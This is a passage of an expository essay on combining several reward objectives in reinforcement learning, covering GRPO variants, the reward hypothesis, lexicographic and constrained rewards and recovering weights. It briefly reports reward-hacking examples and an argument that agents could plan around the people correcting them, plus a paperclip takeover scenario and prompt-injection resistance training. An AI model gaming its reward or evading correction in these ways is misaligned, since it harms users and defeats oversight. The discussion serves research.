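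A weight controls how many points each objective contributes to the total, and so which of two outcomes earns more. But how much the model's behaviour changes when developers adjust the weight depends on how much of one objective the model can gain by giving up some of the other, and on how the algorithm rescales the rewards. Under GDPO, the weight doesn't even fix how much of one original score makes up for a loss in another. Liang and colleagues call reward weights "an unreliable interface for controlling trade-offs".

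Changing the condition for earning a reward can work better. The delivery company could pay its speed bonus only on trips with a safety score of at least 6. Trip A would then earn no speed bonus, however heavily the company weighted speed. The company would still have to choose the threshold.

### Later changes to the method

Several methods published later in 2026 adjust the weights during training. Wang and colleagues reduce the weight on an objective as its average score approaches the maximum. If the format score averages 0.95 and the correctness score 0.40, the simplest version of their rule multiplies the weights by 0.05 and 0.60, so weights that were set equal end up at 12 to 1 in favour of correctness. Their method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons. It does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has already learned on the other objectives, and how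 much a gain on one objective counts against a loss on another changes throughout training.

In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that opposing advantages should not cancel each other out. The stricter version of their method ignores any answer that is above average on one reward and below average on another. On tool calling with two rewards, this version was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the better of GRPO and GDPO on each of three models, though these gains were smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs. In a test of helpfulness and safety, it had the highest overall average on both models tested.

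Such a filter also adds a preference that isn't in the formula's weights. Of the four trips, it would exclude A and B because each is good on one objective and bad on the other. Training would then favour C, although the company's formula gives A, B and C equal value.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) returns to the plain sum and changes only the divisor. It replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of all correlations between pairs of rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Answers with equal totals still get equal advantages. In the two-answer example, this method also loses the size of the difference. When the totals are 0 and 1, one reward varies and the advantages are ±0.5. When the totals are 0 and 2, the difference and the divisor both double, so the advantages are again ±0.5.

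CorrGRPO had the best average score on four programming benchmarks at all four model sizes Hu and colleagues tested. With the largest model, it solved 51.5% of problems, against 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. With the three smaller models, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Hu and colleagues show that, for a given group of answers, CorrGRPO changes the size of GRPO's update but not its direction. Better results can therefore come from changing how much each question counts, even if the algorithm keeps no more information about the separate rewards.

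Another experiment trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Agents earned 1 point for completing the task and 1 for resisting the attack, so an agent that did nothing could earn the same total as one that finished the task but also obeyed the attacker. With a 3-billion-parameter model, CorrGRPO scored 89.6% on a combined measure of usefulness and security on the main test, compared with 60.1% for GRPO. The improvement came from usefulness, since attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases with CorrGRPO and in none with GRPO.

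*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) observes that most of these methods still give every token in an answer the same advantage, and proposes assigning each reward's advantage mainly to the tokens that the reward concerns. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents that use stored facts about a user. An answer can rely too much on one fact and ignore another, and GRPO training reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The method scores the two kinds separately and estimates which tokens each fact influenced by checking how likely the model would have been to write those tokens without it. It balanced the two errors better than GRPO did on all three models trained.

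## When one number is enough

GRPO and its alternatives combine rewards in different ways, but they all train a model on a single total for each answer or token. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about the more basic question of whether a single number can express everything people want from an agent.

### The reward hypothesis and its critics

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which describes every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of one number that an agent receives over time. The expected total is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For the delivery company, this means each moment of driving can be scored so that the vehicle with the highest average total is the one the company wants. The score doesn't have to be a weighted sum of speed and safety.

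*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the paper that Vamplew and colleagues were answering, extended this idea to intelligence itself. Its best argument is that a simple reward can require complex abilities if the world is complex. An agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects may have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand the tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and prefer a general method that also covers them.

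Vamplew and colleagues reverse this argument. A single reward is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors of any length also handles single rewards, but not the other way around. They accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but point out that evolution, which selects only for reproduction, has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. Even if the brain converts these drives to a common scale, their relative weights keep changing, because food matters more to a hungry animal.

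A change in the rate at which an animal trades food against other goals is evidence against fixed weights, but a single reward can account for this if it is larger for food when the animal is hungry. The argument about generality is also less decisive than it looks, because an agent that receives a vector still needs a rule for choosing between vectors, and many such rules calculate a single number later.

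Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger practical argument that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't help anyone write a reward that would make a robot behave like a squirrel. They also compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system built to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Even if a simple reward can produce intelligence, it gives the agent no reason to protect what it leaves out.

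### A reward built from many signals

Silver and Sutton, who both co-wrote *Reward is enough*, later suggested building an agent's reward from measurements of the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a single reward. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Developers would adjust the network using the user's reports of how satisfied they were.

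The exchange rate would then no longer be fixed before training. It could differ between users and change as they gave feedback. But the agent would still receive one number. Silver and Sutton note that one can view the user's feedback as a single overall reward that the network helps to maximise.

*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they do not explain which signal should dominate when two conflict. Suppose that running at five in the morning improves a user's heart rate but takes away an hour of sleep. The network has to weigh the lost sleep against the better heart rate, and a report of general satisfaction is weak evidence for how to do that. Someone who cares mostly about sleep could give the same report as someone who cares mostly about fitness, just as annotators who weigh objectives differently can give the same verdict.

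Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a capable agent would exploit such a reward. An agent rewarded for steps recorded by a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's hours of sleep could drug the user. Developers now deal with such failures by watching the agent, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to stop working once agents can plan around the people who would correct them.

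This is a serious objection to the proposal, but not to using one number, because an agent with separate rewards for steps and sleep could use the same paint shaker. Separate records might help a person notice the trick, since the step count would soar while the heart rate stayed the same.

### Five conditions for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replaced the general dispute with a theorem. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything that an agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. They prove that some reward function matches these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

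- **Completeness:** for any two options, the company either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does so after mixing each of them with the same third option in the same proportion.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
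- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the theory behind the first four conditions in the 1940s. Together, these four guarantee that every history has a value, written u, and that the company prefers whichever gamble has the higher average value. A designer could then make the reward for each step equal to the rise in u, but calculating it might require a record of everything that had happened so far. Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for this record, because it allows the formula

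u(event, then history) = r(event) + γ(event) × u(history)

Here r is the reward for the event and γ is the factor from the last condition. Standard learning algorithms use this kind of reward.

The theorem shows what someone must accept to believe the reward hypothesis, but not whether the hypothesis is true. Psychologists have found many cases in which people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can have a coherent goal and still choose badly. That reply is fair when a company writes down what it wants, but less helpful when the company learns a reward from annotators' choices, because those choices are its only evidence of the goal.

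For one person, transitivity is the easiest condition to accept, but a group can break it. Suppose one manager ranks the trips A, C, B, a second ranks them C, B, A, and a third ranks them B, A, C. Two of the three prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. If the company goes by majority vote, no set of rewards can match its preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than C's, C's higher than B's, and B's higher than A's.

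### Completeness: when neither trip is better

A manager who judges neither trip A at (9, 3) nor trip B at (3, 9) to be better may be indifferent between them or unable to rank them. Equal weights give both trips 6, which treats the manager as indifferent. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used what is now called the small-improvement argument to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank.

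Suppose trip A gets slightly faster and now scores (9.1, 3). The manager agrees that the new trip is better than the old one. If A and B had been exactly equally good, the new trip would also have to be better than B. But the manager may still be unable to say whether the new trip or B is better, because a tenth of a point of speed seems too small to decide between a reckless trip and a slow one. In that case, A and B were not equally good. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang argued that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

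A weighted sum cannot represent this. With equal weights, the new trip earns 6.05 and trip B earns 6, so training favours the new trip. Changing the weights does not help, because any choice of w either ranks one trip above the other or gives them the same total, which treats them as equally good.

The usual reply is that the company must still choose how the vehicle drives, and if it won't rank its options, it leaves the ranking to chance or to the learning algorithm. Refusing to rank can also leave the company worse off. A manager who accepts any swap that isn't clearly for the worse might exchange the trip at (9.1, 3) for B, and then B for the original trip A at (9, 3). Each swap seems acceptable, but together they lose a tenth of a point of speed and gain nothing.

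The reply shows that the company needs a rule for choosing between the trips, but not that one trip is better. The company can avoid the costly pair of swaps by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. It can also represent its uncertainty as a range of weights and count one trip as better only if that trip earns more at every weight in the range.

Suppose the manager accepts any w from 0.48 to 0.52. At 0.52, the trip at (9.1, 3) earns more than B (6.17 against 5.88), but at 0.48 it earns less (5.93 against 6.12), so the two are unranked. A trip with a safety score of 3 beats B at every w in this range only if its speed score is above 9.5. Bowling and colleagues mention that the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without completeness in 1962.

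For training, then, it is probably reasonable to impose completeness, provided the company knows it is doing so. A lead of 0.05 points may reflect a judgment about speed and safety, or only the need to pick something. The reward is the same either way, so a learning algorithm will optimize for the extra 0.05 points.

### Independence: a limit on average safety

Many goals include a limit, such as driving as fast as possible while keeping the average safety score at 5 or above. These goals break the independence condition. Safe RLHF trained language models under a limit of this kind.

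Trip A has a safety score of 3, so a company with this limit would rather always make trip B than always make trip A. Now suppose that half of all trips must be trip B, and the company can choose the other half. Choosing A gives an average of (6, 6), and choosing B gives (3, 9). Both meet the limit, but the first is twice as fast, so the company now prefers A. Mixing each option with the same share of trip B has reversed the company's preference, which violates independence.

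Szepesvári (2020) uses a small example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* to show what this means for training. An agent starts in one of two places, L or R. At L it can stay or move to R, and at R it can only stay. It receives two rewards, called speed and safety here. Staying at L earns 0 on both, and staying at R earns 1 on both. Moving from L to R earns 1 for speed and −1 for safety. Only the first step counts, and the agent must maximise average speed while keeping average safety at 0 or above.

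Suppose the agent starts at L 75% of the time, and let p be the probability that it stays when it starts there. Then

average speed = 0.75 × (1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p

average safety = −0.75 × (1 − p) + 0.25 = 0.75p − 0.5

Safety is at least 0 only if the probability of staying, p, is at least 2/3. Speed falls as p rises, so the best policy sets p to 2/3.

A designer might hope to get this policy from a single reward by multiplying safety by some number and adding the result to speed. The multiplier that matches the limit is 1.

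| Probability of staying at L | Average speed | Average safety | Meets the limit | Speed + 1 × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | No | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.50 |

When the multiplier is 1, every policy earns 0.5, so the combined reward gives the agent no reason to choose the best policy over one that breaks the limit. If the multiplier is slightly below 1, the agent earns most by always moving, which breaks the limit. If it is slightly above 1, the agent earns most by always staying, which gives up half the speed it could have had. No multiplier singles out the best policy, which stays two-thirds of the time. Szepesvári calls the belief that one would the scalarization fallacy.

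The best policy also depends on where the agent usually starts. If it starts at L only 60% of the time, the best probability of staying there falls from 2/3 to 1/3, because the safe starts at R now offset more of the risky moves. But for ordinary rewards, there is always a policy that is best from every starting point and never needs to choose at random.

Training can still find such policies if the multiplier keeps changing. Szepesvári describes a method that adjusts the policy gradually and the multiplier quickly in response to any violation of the limit. In a simple simulation, the method swung back and forth and was slow to settle. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) reports worse swings in a simulated walker trained to walk while keeping its height below a limit. In a single training run, the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

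Standard methods guarantee only that the average of all the policies during training approaches the best one, which is little help to someone who has to use the final policy. Moskovitz and colleagues change each update to account for how the previous one differed, and prove that in theory the final policy then approaches the best one too. They also note an exception to the scalarization fallacy. If the limit is extremely strict or extremely loose, one of the rewards dominates, and a fixed combination comes close to the right behaviour. Satinder Singh, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, also helped develop this method.

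Szepesvári observes that random policies are also hard to justify in fields such as autonomous driving, where people want to know why a vehicle did what it did. But in the example, ruling out randomness lowers the best policy's reward for speed from 0.5 to 0.25. In larger problems, even finding out whether any non-random policy meets the limits can take an impractical amount of computation.

Bowling and colleagues respond that goals with such limits are not counterexamples to their theorem, because those goals violate independence and continuity and so fall outside what the theorem counts as a goal. This correctly defends the theorem, but whether it shows that something is wrong with the goals depends on what the limit is for. If a city limits the average pollution from a fleet, a clean trip does make up for a dirty one. If it limits the average danger to pedestrians, a careful trip down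 one street offsets a reckless trip down another in the average, but doesn't make the people on the second street any safer.

A company that wants every trip to be safe can express this without violating independence, using a single number that isn't a weighted sum. Its reward could equal the speed score when safety is at least 5, and −100 otherwise. Like a crash penalty, though, this reward implies an acceptable rate of failure, so a fast enough trip can be worth some risk of safety falling below 5.

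### Continuity: safety before everything else

Continuity requires a break-even point. If the company prefers a fast trip to a slow one and a slow trip to a fatal crash, there must be some chance of a crash at which it is indifferent between the slow trip and the risky fast one. The accepted crash rates that Knox and colleagues calculated are break-even points of this kind. Someone who thinks that no gain in speed could justify any risk of a fatal crash rejects continuity.

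Designers can give safety strict priority over speed by comparing safety first and using speed only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that meet every von Neumann–Morgenstern condition except continuity can be represented by lists of numbers compared in this order. The theorem doesn't specify how many numbers each list needs.

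In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a simple case in which two numbers are enough. Their condition, Safety First, is that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every option that certainly avoids it. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers can represent each option. The first depends only on the probability of staying safe, and the second measures how good the safe outcomes are. An agent compares the second number only when the probabilities of safety are exactly equal.

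A large enough weight on safety always gives it priority over speed when trips have whole-number scores and their outcomes are certain. If the reward is speed + 11 × safety, one point of safety adds more than all ten points of speed. A trip with speed 0 and safety 4 therefore earns 44, while a trip with speed 10 and safety 3 earns 43.

When outcomes are uncertain, a large multiplier on safety no longer guarantees that the safer option gets the higher reward. Suppose the reward is speed plus 11 times safety, and a fast trip scores (10, 4) on speed and safety 95% of the time and (10, 3) the other 5%. Its average reward is 53.45, compared with 44 for a slow trip that always scores (0, 4), although its average safety is lower. Raising the multiplier reduces the acceptable risk but doesn't eliminate it. With a multiplier of 1,000, one extra point of speed still justifies any chance below one in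 a thousand of losing a point of safety.

Lexicographic rewards avoid some of the difficulties of limits on averages. They satisfy independence, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, some non-random policy is always best from every starting point. In their example, an agent has to reach a target beyond an unsafe region. With strict priority for safety, the agent goes around the region. With a penalty for risk, it cuts across part of the region to save distance. With a limit on risk, it may do either, depending on how strict the limit is.

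The main objection is that strict priority would make speed almost irrelevant to a delivery vehicle. Two routes are hardly ever exactly equally safe, so the vehicle would rarely compare their speeds. Every trip also carries some risk, so if the vehicle could stay in the depot without any, it would never leave. Some earlier algorithms allow a little slack, so that a lower-priority objective counts when options are almost equally safe. But someone then has to decide how much slack to allow, which is another judgment about how much risk a faster delivery is worth.

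Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic rewards suit only objectives that people cannot trade off, and that these may be uncommon. Their example is an AI system whose first priority is to stay inside a closed test environment. An agent may be able to avoid leaving entirely, in which case its other objectives still affect its choices. Continuity seems a more reasonable assumption for driving, where residents and companies already accept some risk in return for having vehicles on the road.

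### What the condition on time requires

Temporal γ-indifference restricts how the past can affect what the company wants next. A trip the vehicle has just made may weaken the company's preference between two possible afternoons, but it cannot reverse that preference.

A company that wants a balanced day violates this condition. Suppose it judges a day by the lower of its total speed and total safety scores. After trip A in the morning, it prefers B in the afternoon, which gives totals of (12, 12), to another A, which gives (18, 6). After trip B in the morning, it prefers A. Because the afternoon preference depends on the morning's trip, no reward based only on the latest trip can match it. A reward that also depends on a record of the morning's scores can. The vehicle still receives a single number, but someone has to decide in advance what the record must include.

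*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that the same problem arises when objectives differ in how much the future matters. In its example, an agent chooses each day between play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by 10%. The agent adds up the value of both.

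| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it postpones work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. A delivery company could fall into the same pattern if it cared about speed mainly for today but about its safety record for years ahead. Each morning, the best plan would be to rush today and drive carefully from tomorrow.

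The agent's method of adding the two values was reasonable. John Harsanyi proved that a weighted sum is the only way to combine several sets of preferences if two conditions hold. Each set and the combination must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the combination must rank two options equally whenever every individual set does. This is one of the best arguments for weighted sums, and it applies to the separate objectives of one company as well as to the preferences of different people.

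Pitis adds the requirement that an agent's preferences today about its actions tomorrow must agree with the preferences it will have tomorrow. If objectives may discount the future at different rates, no fixed weights can meet all the requirements. If they all discount it at the same rate, fixed weights can meet them.

The solution is for the agent to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor every day. After one day, the weight on play has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and the weight on work has fallen from 1 to 0.9. Working every day from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70, while playing once more before starting work is worth 0.25 + 2.43, or 2.68. The agent therefore keeps to its plan. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective.

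The drawback is that the agent keeps its first-day priorities forever, even if the people it serves change their minds. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old priorities fade. In one variation of the example, where the agent comes to prefer occasional play, a slow fade preserved 3.198 of the original plan's value of 3.200, and the new preference took over after about 50 days.

### One number need not be a weighted sum

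Harsanyi's theorem is about the values each objective assigns to outcomes, and these need not increase linearly with the raw scores. A goal can therefore satisfy all five of Bowling and colleagues' conditions without corresponding to any weighted sum of speed and safety scores.

Suppose the delivery company can train its vehicle in three ways. The fast policy scores (10, 0) on every trip, the slow policy scores (0, 10), and the moderate policy scores (4, 4). The moderate policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other available policy is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. But no choice of weights gives it the highest combined reward. Its combined reward is always 4, while the fast policy's is 10w and the slow policy's is 10 × (1 − w), and at least one of these is always 5 or more.

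This kind of gap is an argument against weighted sums, though Vamplew and colleagues use it against single rewards. Other formulas that produce a single number can favor the moderate policy. For example, if the reward for each trip is the lower of its two scores, the fast and slow policies earn 0 and the moderate policy earns 4.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, defend weighted sums for cases where policies can choose at random. A vehicle that flips a coin before each trip to decide between fast and slow driving averages (5, 5). That beats the moderate policy on both objectives, so the moderate policy is no longer Pareto-optimal once such mixtures are available. They prove that, with random choice, any point on a straight line between two achievable averages is also achievable. This removes the gaps where weighted sums miss good options, and every Pareto-optimal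 policy is best for some set of weights.

However, the vehicle never makes a trip that scores (5, 5), and half of its trips score 0 for safety. Whether the mixture is better than the moderate policy depends on whether the company combines the scores before or after averaging over trips.

| Policy | Average scores | Sum with w = 0.5 | Lower of the two averages | Average of each trip's lower score |
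|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between fast and slow | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

As with the totals for a day's trips, the order of scoring and averaging matters for the lower score but not for a weighted sum. Here, the coin flip wins if we average first, and the moderate policy wins if we score each trip first. Scoring each trip and then averaging satisfies independence, because each trip's value doesn't depend on the other trips. Taking the lower of the two averages violates independence, because the fast and slow policies are worth nothing separately but 5 when mixed.

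Even a company that cares only about averages would struggle to get the mixture it wanted from a weighted sum. At equal weights, the fast policy, the slow policy and every mixture of them earn the same total, as in Szepesvári's example. At any other weights, one of the two pure policies earns the most. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to such extreme policies. Mixtures are allowed only at exact weights, so a tiny error rules them out, and even the right weights don't determine which mixture the agent learns.

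Their remedy is to add a bonus for spreading choices over several actions. With w at 0.6, a fast trip earns 6 and a slow trip earns 4, so without the bonus the vehicle learns to drive fast every time. If the bonus is twice the entropy of its choice, measured with natural logarithms, the vehicle earns most by driving fast on about 73% of trips. Changing the weights then shifts the mixture gradually. The method performed well on standard simulated robot tasks. But the vehicle would still score 0 for safety on nearly three-quarters of its trips. If the company cares about the people each trip endangers, its scoring must make such driving unattractive. No weights on these speed and safety scores can do that without favouring the slow policy.

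## What can be recovered after training

The company that wrote a reward can look up its weights, but anyone else may have to infer them from surviving records. Suppose a city inspector wants to know how much safety the delivery vehicle gives up for speed, but the company has closed and nobody can find its formula. The inspector may have a log of rewards, the speed and safety scores of past trips, a record of which trips a manager chose, or only annotators' verdicts. The kinds of records that survive affect what the inspector can find out more than the number of trips they cover.

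### Only the totals

Suppose the log describes every trip the vehicle could ever make and gives the reward for each. Even this complete log does not show how much each objective contributed. Choose any rule g that assigns a number to every trip. Then, for every trip,

R = g + (R − g)

Whatever g is, g and R − g add up to the reward R, so nothing in the log rules out g as the contribution of one objective. With w at 0.7, trip A's reward of 7.2 consists of 6.3 points from speed and 0.9 from safety. But a split into 3.6 and 3.6 also fits, and so does one in which g is the number of left turns on the route. Adding trips to the log does not rule out any of these splits, because the two parts add up to the reward for each new trip as well.

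Knowing what each part of the reward depends on helps. Suppose a former engineer remembers that one part depended only on delivery time and the other only on near misses. If two trips had the same number of near misses, any difference in their rewards must come from delivery time. By comparing enough such pairs, the inspector could reconstruct both parts, except for a constant that might belong to either. But if faster trips always had more near misses, there would be no such pairs.

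### Algorithms that split a reward

Some learning algorithms try to split a single reward into parts without any information about the objectives. This is called reward decomposition. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, point out that any reward has an "endless array" of decompositions. They look for one in which an agent that pursues one part collects little of the others, and no part is zero everywhere.

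Their algorithm trains a separate policy for each part of the reward. It then adjusts the split so that each policy collects as much of its own part and as little of the rest as possible. They tried it on a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. When they asked for four parts, the algorithm could give each corner its own part, but some runs went wrong early, and one put all four corners into the same part. In their main experiments, they made four splits each time and kept the one that best met the conditions.

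The method would give the wrong answer for the delivery vehicle even if it worked perfectly. Grimm and Singh prove that, under certain conditions, the best split assigns each reward entirely to one part. All 7.2 points for trip A would then go to one part, although speed and safety both contributed to them.

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tested another method on Atari games. In *Seaquest*, a submarine earns points for shooting sharks and rescuing divers, but the agent received only the total. The algorithm had to predict future points as the sum of two parts. To stop it from assigning all the points to one part or half to each, the researchers favoured splits in which the best actions for the two parts had different results.

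One part of the reward grew mainly when the submarine was near the surface, where it rescues divers and refills its oxygen. The other part grew when the submarine shot sharks. An agent that pursued only the second part attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen. Splitting the reward also helped learning, since the agent beat the standard algorithm it was built on in the six games tested.

The method suits *Seaquest* because shooting and rescuing are separate events that call for different actions, and researchers who know the game can check whether the parts make sense. A delivery trip, however, earns points for speed and safety at the same time, and an inspector who doesn't know the objectives has nothing to check the parts against.

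A split can also match the total rewards exactly and have nothing to do with the objectives. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits rewards because some learning algorithms use logarithms, which work only for positive numbers. One part holds the gains and the other holds the size of the losses, so subtracting the second from the first gives the original reward.

### Scores and totals

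If the inspector has the scores as well as the rewards, a single trip may be enough. For trip A at (9, 3), the earlier formula for w, with a reward of 7.2 instead of 6, gives

w = (7.2 − 3) / (9 − 3) = 0.7

Trip C can't be used to find w, because it earns 6 at any weight, and trips whose two scores are nearly equal are almost as unhelpful. If the logged reward could be off by 0.05, trip A still gives w to within 0.01, but an estimate from a trip at (6.1, 6) could be off by 0.5. An agent could do the same calculation during training if its sensors let it estimate both scores, though standard algorithms don't do this.

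The formula assumes that the weights add up to 1 and that the reward contains nothing else. An inspector who isn't sure of this has to find three numbers, a, b and c, in

R = a × speed + b × safety + c

Trips A, B and C are not enough for this, even though there are three of them. Their rewards of 7.2, 4.8 and 6.0 fit the true formula, with a = 0.7, b = 0.3 and c = 0, but they fit equally well with a = 0.4, b = 0 and c = 3.6, which gives safety no weight. In these trips, every extra point of speed comes with one point less safety, so the inspector cannot separate the two effects. A trip that breaks this pattern would let the inspector tell the formulas apart. For example, a trip D at (7, 6) would have a reward of 6.7 under the first formula and 6.4 under the second.

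The reward may also not be a weighted sum. Suppose it was the lower of the two scores. Trips A and B would both earn 3, but the inspector would calculate a w of 0 from trip A and a w of 1 from trip B. This contradiction would be a warning that the reward was not a weighted sum. But if every trip in the log had a higher score for speed than for safety, they would all give a w of 0, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that the reward ignored speed.

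*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) studies this problem for evaluators such as peer reviewers. It proves that wrongly assuming they use a weighted sum can distort what researchers learn about their preferences, including which criteria matter most. It proposes an algorithm that can learn any rule under which a higher score never lowers the overall value, and proves that the algorithm performs as well as fitting a weighted sum, up to a constant factor.

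### Scores and choices

People rarely give a total score to what they want, but they do make choices. Suppose a manager chose trip A over trips C, D and E, where E is at (10, 0), very fast but with no points for safety. If the manager's preferences match a weighted sum, trip A is worth 3 + 6w, and each rejected trip limits the possible values of w.

| Rejected trip | Value | What the choice implies |
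|---|---|---|
| C (6, 6) | 6 | w is above 0.5 |
| D (7, 6) | 6 + w | w is above 0.6 |
| E (10, 0) | 10w | w is below 0.75 |

So w is between 0.6 and 0.75, which means the manager would give up 1.5 to 3 points of safety for a point of speed. The comparison with C doesn't narrow this range any further once the inspector knows about D.

If the manager always applies the same weight, repeating the choice will not narrow this range, because every weight in it leads to the same choice. A new option can narrow it, such as a trip at (8, 5). That trip is worth 5 + 3w, which is more than A if w is below two thirds and less if w is above. Whichever trip the manager picks, the range shrinks by about half. Ten well-chosen comparisons would make it about a thousand times narrower.

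*Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) infers weights from people's preferences, so they don't have to state precise numbers. It also infers their aspiration levels, the results they hope to reach on each objective. The quality of these estimates depends on whether people's answers are consistent.

Answers are often inconsistent because they come from different people. If one manager chose A over D and another chose B over C, no single weight would fit both choices, since the first requires a w above 0.6 and the second a w below 0.5. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) assumes that all the choices come from one set of weights, which is not true of experts with private weights, like those in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. It also assumes that the options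 differ in enough ways, and trips A, B and C do not meet this condition.

Repetition does help if the manager's choices vary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a manager with a weight w of 0.7 picks A over C about 77% of the time, because A is worth 1.2 points more. An inspector who saw enough choices to estimate that percentage could use it to calculate the 1.2-point gap, and then the weight.

This calculation depends on knowing how random the manager's choices are. A steadier manager with a w of 0.6, whose choices respond twice as strongly to each point, would also pick A over C 77% of the time. Their choices between A and E would distinguish the two managers, since the first would pick A 55% of the time and the steadier one 77%.

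### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. The inspector could film a skilled driver, or the trained vehicle itself, and look for a reward that this driving would maximise. Each route the driver could have taken but didn't is like a rejected trip. The roads determine which alternatives the driver had, so filming in a new district may reveal much more about the reward than filming the same junction for a year.

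*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much uncertainty about a reward remains even with unlimited evidence of different kinds. The paper calls a reward partially identifiable if the evidence rules out some rewards but still fits more than one.

| Unlimited evidence | What stays unknown about the reward |
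|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an agent that always acts optimally | Anything that doesn't change which actions are best |
| Demonstrations by an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Some bonuses that cancel out, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, without mistakes | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments more |
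| The same comparisons with Bradley–Terry mistakes at a known rate | Nothing about events that can happen |

The last two rows show that mistakes can be informative. A manager who never errs reveals only which option is better. If the manager errs more often when the options are close, the errors also reveal how close they are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on people making exactly the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

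Bonuses that cancel out can make a reward look different without affecting behaviour. Suppose a vehicle earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 100 for a crash. An engineer adds 5 points for getting halfway and subtracts 5 at the end of any trip that got that far. The vehicle now earns 5 points when it makes a delivery and loses 105 if it crashes after the halfway point, but the total for every trip is the same as before. Nobody could tell the two versions apart by watching the vehicle, although the penalties in the code differ. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the engineer has to adjust the amounts so that they still cancel.

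A more serious problem arises when an action has more than one possible outcome. Suppose that when the driver brakes on a wet road, the car stops cleanly half the time and skids the other half. A reward of 1 for stopping and −1 for skidding averages 0, and so does a reward of −10 for stopping and 10 for skidding. If the driver responds only to averages, their demonstrations would fit both rewards. But if the company fitted better tyres and the car stopped cleanly 90% of the time, braking would earn 0.8 on average under the first reward and −8 under the second.

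Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity matters when actions have different effects in a new environment, because a reward learned in the old one may then give no guarantee about behaviour. They suggest combining evidence from several environments. If the inspector could learn the average reward for braking with each set of tyres, only rewards of 1 for stopping and −1 for skidding would fit both averages.

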